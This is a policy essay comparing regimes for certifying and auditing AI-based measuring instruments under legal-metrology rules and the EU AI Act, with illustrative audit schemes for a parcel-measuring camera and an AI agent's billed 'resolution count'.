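
An authority, or the parties to a contract, could control an AI measurement in four main ways:

- An authority approves each version of the software, and inspectors check the instruments in use.
- An authority approves the supplier's quality system, along with a plan of permitted changes. This combines the European route of full quality assurance with the change plans used for medical devices.
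- An independent auditor continuously samples live readings and compares them with reference values.
- The contract gives the buyer rights to audits and refunds, and nobody issues a certificate.

The ratings below are inferences from how each regime works, not measured results.

| Regime | Cost | Speed of updates | Protection | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each version | High for every version | Weeks or months | An outsider tests the software before anyone pays by it | Faults that the tests don't cover |
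| Approval of the supplier and its planned changes | High at first, then low | Days | The limits are fixed before the supplier has a version to defend | The supplier does most of the testing |
| Sampling of live readings | Steady, whatever the number of versions | Immediate | The audit measures the errors that people pay for | It finds them only after billing, and needs reference values |
| Contract without a certificate | Low until somebody audits | Immediate | The buyer gets money back for proven errors | The buyer has to notice the error, pay for the audit and argue the case |

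Continuous sampling would have found the faulty electricity meters fastest if somebody had compared enough of them with a reference in people's homes. It would be a poor safeguard against speed camera errors, because a refund doesn't fully compensate a driver who has lost a licence.

Approving the supplier has a practical advantage in Europe because a harmonised standard for quality management systems appeared in October 2026. It was the only one published by then for the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service page updated that month. The others were still in development after the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. But approving a company's quality system doesn't establish how accurately its camera measures a bag, so this regime also needs numerical limits.

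### Can the existing rules absorb AI?

Thiel argues that the existing rules for software can largely cover AI in measuring instruments. He says the AI modules in today's instruments were trained during design and don't change in use, so the manufacturer can update them like any other software. For models that do learn in use, he relies on D 31's rules for dynamic modules.

Lawmakers recently took a similar approach to machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, most of the AI Act's direct requirements no longer apply to machinery. The Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, with effect from August 2028. The EU could likewise put rules for learned models into the measuring directive, so that notified bodies would have only one law to apply.

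The opposing view is that a fixed hash and a single round of tests can't control software that changes. In *Legal Metrology in the Age of AI Regulation 2024/1689* (2025), the testing company NMi lists keeping systems compliant as they evolve after deployment as one of the sector's challenges. PTB's experiment with vehicle pictures supports this view, since the logged hashes couldn't distinguish a network that had been trained further from one that had been replaced. Thiel himself writes that self-adapting instruments don't exist yet, so D 31's rules for them haven't been tested in practice. He also expects software testing to need new skills and tools.

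The objection holds for models that learn in use but is weaker for frozen ones. If the weights of a camera's neural network stay fixed, a matching hash shows that the test results still apply to it, and the remaining question is whether the tests included enough kinds of parcel. Existing rules can therefore cover how AI software is identified, logged and updated. They don't provide evidence of accuracy after the software or the parcels change, and sampling live readings is the most direct way to get it.

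### Would certification freeze improvement?

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly postponed the problem. The paper addresses the Act in general rather than measuring instruments, but its concern applies to any regime that delays improved software. Developing standards adds to the delay. It takes six years on average, which the Commission wants to cut to four, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

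The cost of waiting depends on how often updates make things worse. Suppose a carrier bills €2 million a month and its cameras overcharge by 1%. A good update reduces this to 0.4%, which saves senders €12,000 a month. A bad one raises it to 4%, which costs them €60,000 before an audit finds the fault a month later. If approval takes three months and stops every bad update, then

- each good update arrives late, at a cost to senders of €36,000
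- each bad update released without approval costs them €60,000

Let *p* be the share of updates that are bad. Releasing without approval is better for senders if

*p* × 60,000 < (1 − *p*) × 36,000

which means if fewer than 37.5% of updates are bad. Most manufacturers should manage that, so slow approval would hurt the people it is meant to protect. But if approval takes a week, the cost of delay drops to about €3,000, and releasing without approval is better only if fewer than about 5% are bad. (All these figures are invented.) The argument about freezing is therefore a good one against slow approval and a weak one against fast approval under a plan agreed in advance. Refunds shift the balance towards early release, because senders then get back what a bad update cost them.

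Certification could also overload examiners. If an authority handled 60 AI instruments, each updated monthly, and needed ten days to examine each version, the work would take 7,200 days a year, or 36 examiners working 200 days each. If it instead spent 20 days a year on each manufacturer's plan and one day on each version's test report, the work would take 1,920 days, or about ten examiners. They would still need scarce expertise, and NMi wants notified bodies to train staff and develop joint methods with AI experts.

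AI might take over some of the paperwork. Thiel mentions research on software that checks manufacturers' documents against the rules. *Assessing the Viability of On-Device Language Models in Legally Controlled Measuring Instruments* (Moni, Peters and colleagues, 2025) proposes small language models that would run inside an instrument, check its compliance in real time and produce legally admissible documents. This could save examiners time, but someone independent would have to check the model's conclusions, and physical tests, such as measuring a shiny bag with a ruler, would still be needed.

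### Choosing by risk

OIML gives the committees that write its Recommendations a list of factors for setting an instrument's risk level. The committees use that level to decide how strong the software protection and the examination should be. The table uses the same factors to choose between regimes, which is an inference.

| Factor in D 31 | Parcel camera | Resolution count |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what is measured | Small for each parcel, large across all senders | 99 cents a case, often thousands of dollars a month |
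| Motive for fraud | The carrier earns more from high readings | The vendor earns more from a high count |
| Exposure to fraud | The carrier has the camera to itself | The vendor controls the whole system |
| Consequences of error | Overcharging, worst for senders of difficult parcels | Overcharging and misleading figures about the agent |
| Repeating the measurement | Possible until the parcel leaves the carrier | People can read the same conversation again |
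| Checking it later | Difficult, even with an image | Possible if the vendor keeps the full record |
| What the industry can comply with | The manufacturer has the weights and can test with objects of known size | The vendor may have no access to the weights, and readers disagree |

The choice of regime depends on whether the measurement can be checked later, because the motive for fraud is similar in both cases. A sender who receives a doubtful invoice no longer has the parcel to measure and has little influence over the carrier's terms, so somebody should test the camera before it sets any charges. Good reference values make that test possible and let an authority write clear limits into a plan for later versions. Approval of the supplier and its planned changes, combined with random audits, therefore suits the camera best.

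A contract backed by independent sampling suits the resolution count better than advance certification. The evidence remains available after billing and the buyer is a business with a contract, so a later audit can correct most errors. Authorities also have no agreed test for approving the system in advance, so a certificate would imply more certainty than anyone has.

A speed camera with a learned model needs the strictest regime because its measurements lead to penalties and the driver can't repeat or check them. An authority should approve every version, the model shouldn't learn in use, and the camera should store enough data for an expert to look for a gross error.

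### A scheme for the parcel camera

In the table, "inference" marks a choice that no existing rule prescribes.

| Element | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Edge lengths of the smallest rectangular box that encloses the parcel, ignoring loose straps | European law, but ignoring straps is inference |
| Error limit | 10 mm for any edge, and 2 mm for the average error in each group of parcels | Inference |
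| Sealed items | Weights, image processing and rounding rule under one hash, changes to the scale factor in an audit trail, and a physical seal on the bracket | D 31 for protecting software and parameters, inference for the selection |
| Update rule | Traced updates within an approved plan, and no learning in use | D 31 for traced updates, inference for the rest |
| Audit sample | 150 random parcels from each of three groups every quarter, and a reference block under every camera once a week | Inference |
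| Record | Dimensions, time, instrument, consecutive number and signature, plus the image and the software identification | D 31, but adding the image and the software identification is inference |
| Remedy | A refund for a wrong reading, and a credit for the whole group if its average is outside the limit | Inference |

The authority should name the three groups in advance. They could be rigid boxes, matt bags and shiny bags. Without the limit on the average, a camera that always measured shiny bags 9 mm too long would pass every time.

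The sample size follows from the limit on the average. If individual errors vary with a standard deviation of 4 mm, the expanded uncertainty of the average of 150 parcels is

2 × 4 / √150 = 0.65 mm

which is just under a third of the 2 mm limit, as OIML's rule of thumb requires. If all 150 readings are also within 10 mm, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the group's readings are outside that limit. A single reading outside it should lead to a larger sample, not an immediate ban. Even if only one reading in 200 were outside the limit, a sample of 150 would contain at least one such reading 53% of the time.

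Measuring 450 parcels at two minutes each takes 15 hours a quarter, plus travel. The sample has to come from depots across the carrier's network, and it mainly tests the shared software. The weekly test with the block takes a minute and finds individual cameras that forklifts have knocked. Depot staff can do that test, but an inspector should repeat it at some depots without notice, because the staff work for the carrier.

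Updates would follow the kind of plan outlined earlier for this camera, and the authority would add each new version to the certificate within a week of receiving its test report. In countries that don't allow traced updates, a verifier would still have to visit every camera. The ban on learning could end once a manufacturer can show that its cameras test new weights on reference objects before using them.

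Suppose an audit finds that edges of shiny bags measure 9 mm too long on average. A bag of 400 × 300 × 200 mm then measures 409 × 309 × 209 mm, and its measured volume is about 10% too high. If charges are proportional to volume and the carrier billed €300,000 for similar bags since the last audit that the group passed, it would have to return about €27,000. The carrier could credit senders' accounts automatically. Few people would file a claim for a euro, so a remedy that depends on individual claims would leave most of the money with the carrier.

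### A scheme for the resolution count

The following choices are all inferences, because no law prescribes them. The sealed items and the record adapt ideas from D 31.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Conversations in a month in which the agent met the customer's request and the customer didn't raise it again on any channel within seven days |
| Error limit | Wrong charges in no more than 5% of billed cases, missed resolutions in no more than 5% of unbilled ones, and no more than 10% of either in any language |
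| Sealed items | Model version, prompt, threshold, selection of messages, waiting period and price rule, under one hash that the deployer and the auditor receive |
| Update rule | 30 days' notice and a comparison of both models on the same 500 conversations, with an unannounced change treated as a broken seal |
| Audit sample | 1,500 billed and 500 unbilled conversations every quarter, drawn at random across all deployers |
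| Record | The full input, output, settings and software version for every conversation, billed or not |
| Remedy | A refund for each wrong charge, and a refund of the estimated net overcharge if the audit finds a rate above the limit |

This measurand is a better indication that the customer's problem was solved than "the customer did not ask again in the chat". It depends on the deployer's telephone and email records, which the vendor can't see. The deployer would gain by reporting too many repeat contacts, so the auditor has to check a sample of those reports as well.

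The size of the billed sample allows for readers' mistakes. Suppose readers flag 90% of wrong charges and accept 98% of correct ones, and the auditor estimates these rates from 200 charges known to be wrong and 1,200 known to be correct. If the true rate of wrong charges is 5%, a billed sample of 1,500 gives a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, a third of the limit. With only 200 known correct charges, the margin would be about 2.5 points.

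Reading 2,000 conversations a quarter at three minutes each takes 400 hours a year, and testing the readers once a year takes another 70. At $30 an hour, those 470 hours cost $14,100. If the vendor has 1,000 deployers that each pay about $6,000 a month, the audit costs about 0.02% of what they pay. Auditors charge more than the readers' wages, but even ten times that amount would be 0.2%.

For a deployer with 18,000 billed and 12,000 unbilled conversations in a quarter, suppose the audit finds that 8% of billed cases were wrong and 2% of unbilled cases were really resolved:

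- 8% × 18,000 = 1,440 wrong charges
- 2% × 12,000 = 240 missed resolutions

The vendor would refund the difference of 1,200 cases, or $1,188 at 99 cents each. Because the rates are averages across all deployers, either party should be able to request a separate sample of that deployer's conversations. The party that requests it should pay for it unless the result clearly differs from the average.

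This scheme depends on buyers who can negotiate. A business that buys the minimum of 50 outcomes pays $49.50 a month and has to accept the vendor's standard terms. If audit rights remain rare in those terms, a legislature could require shared audits for any vendor that bills by its own count, without requiring approval of the software. The auditor would need legal powers similar to those the 2026 amendment gives the EU's AI Office, which can order the operator of a system it supervises to give access to the system, explain it and keep the relevant data. At 0.02% of billing, shared audits would cost the smallest buyer about a cent a month.
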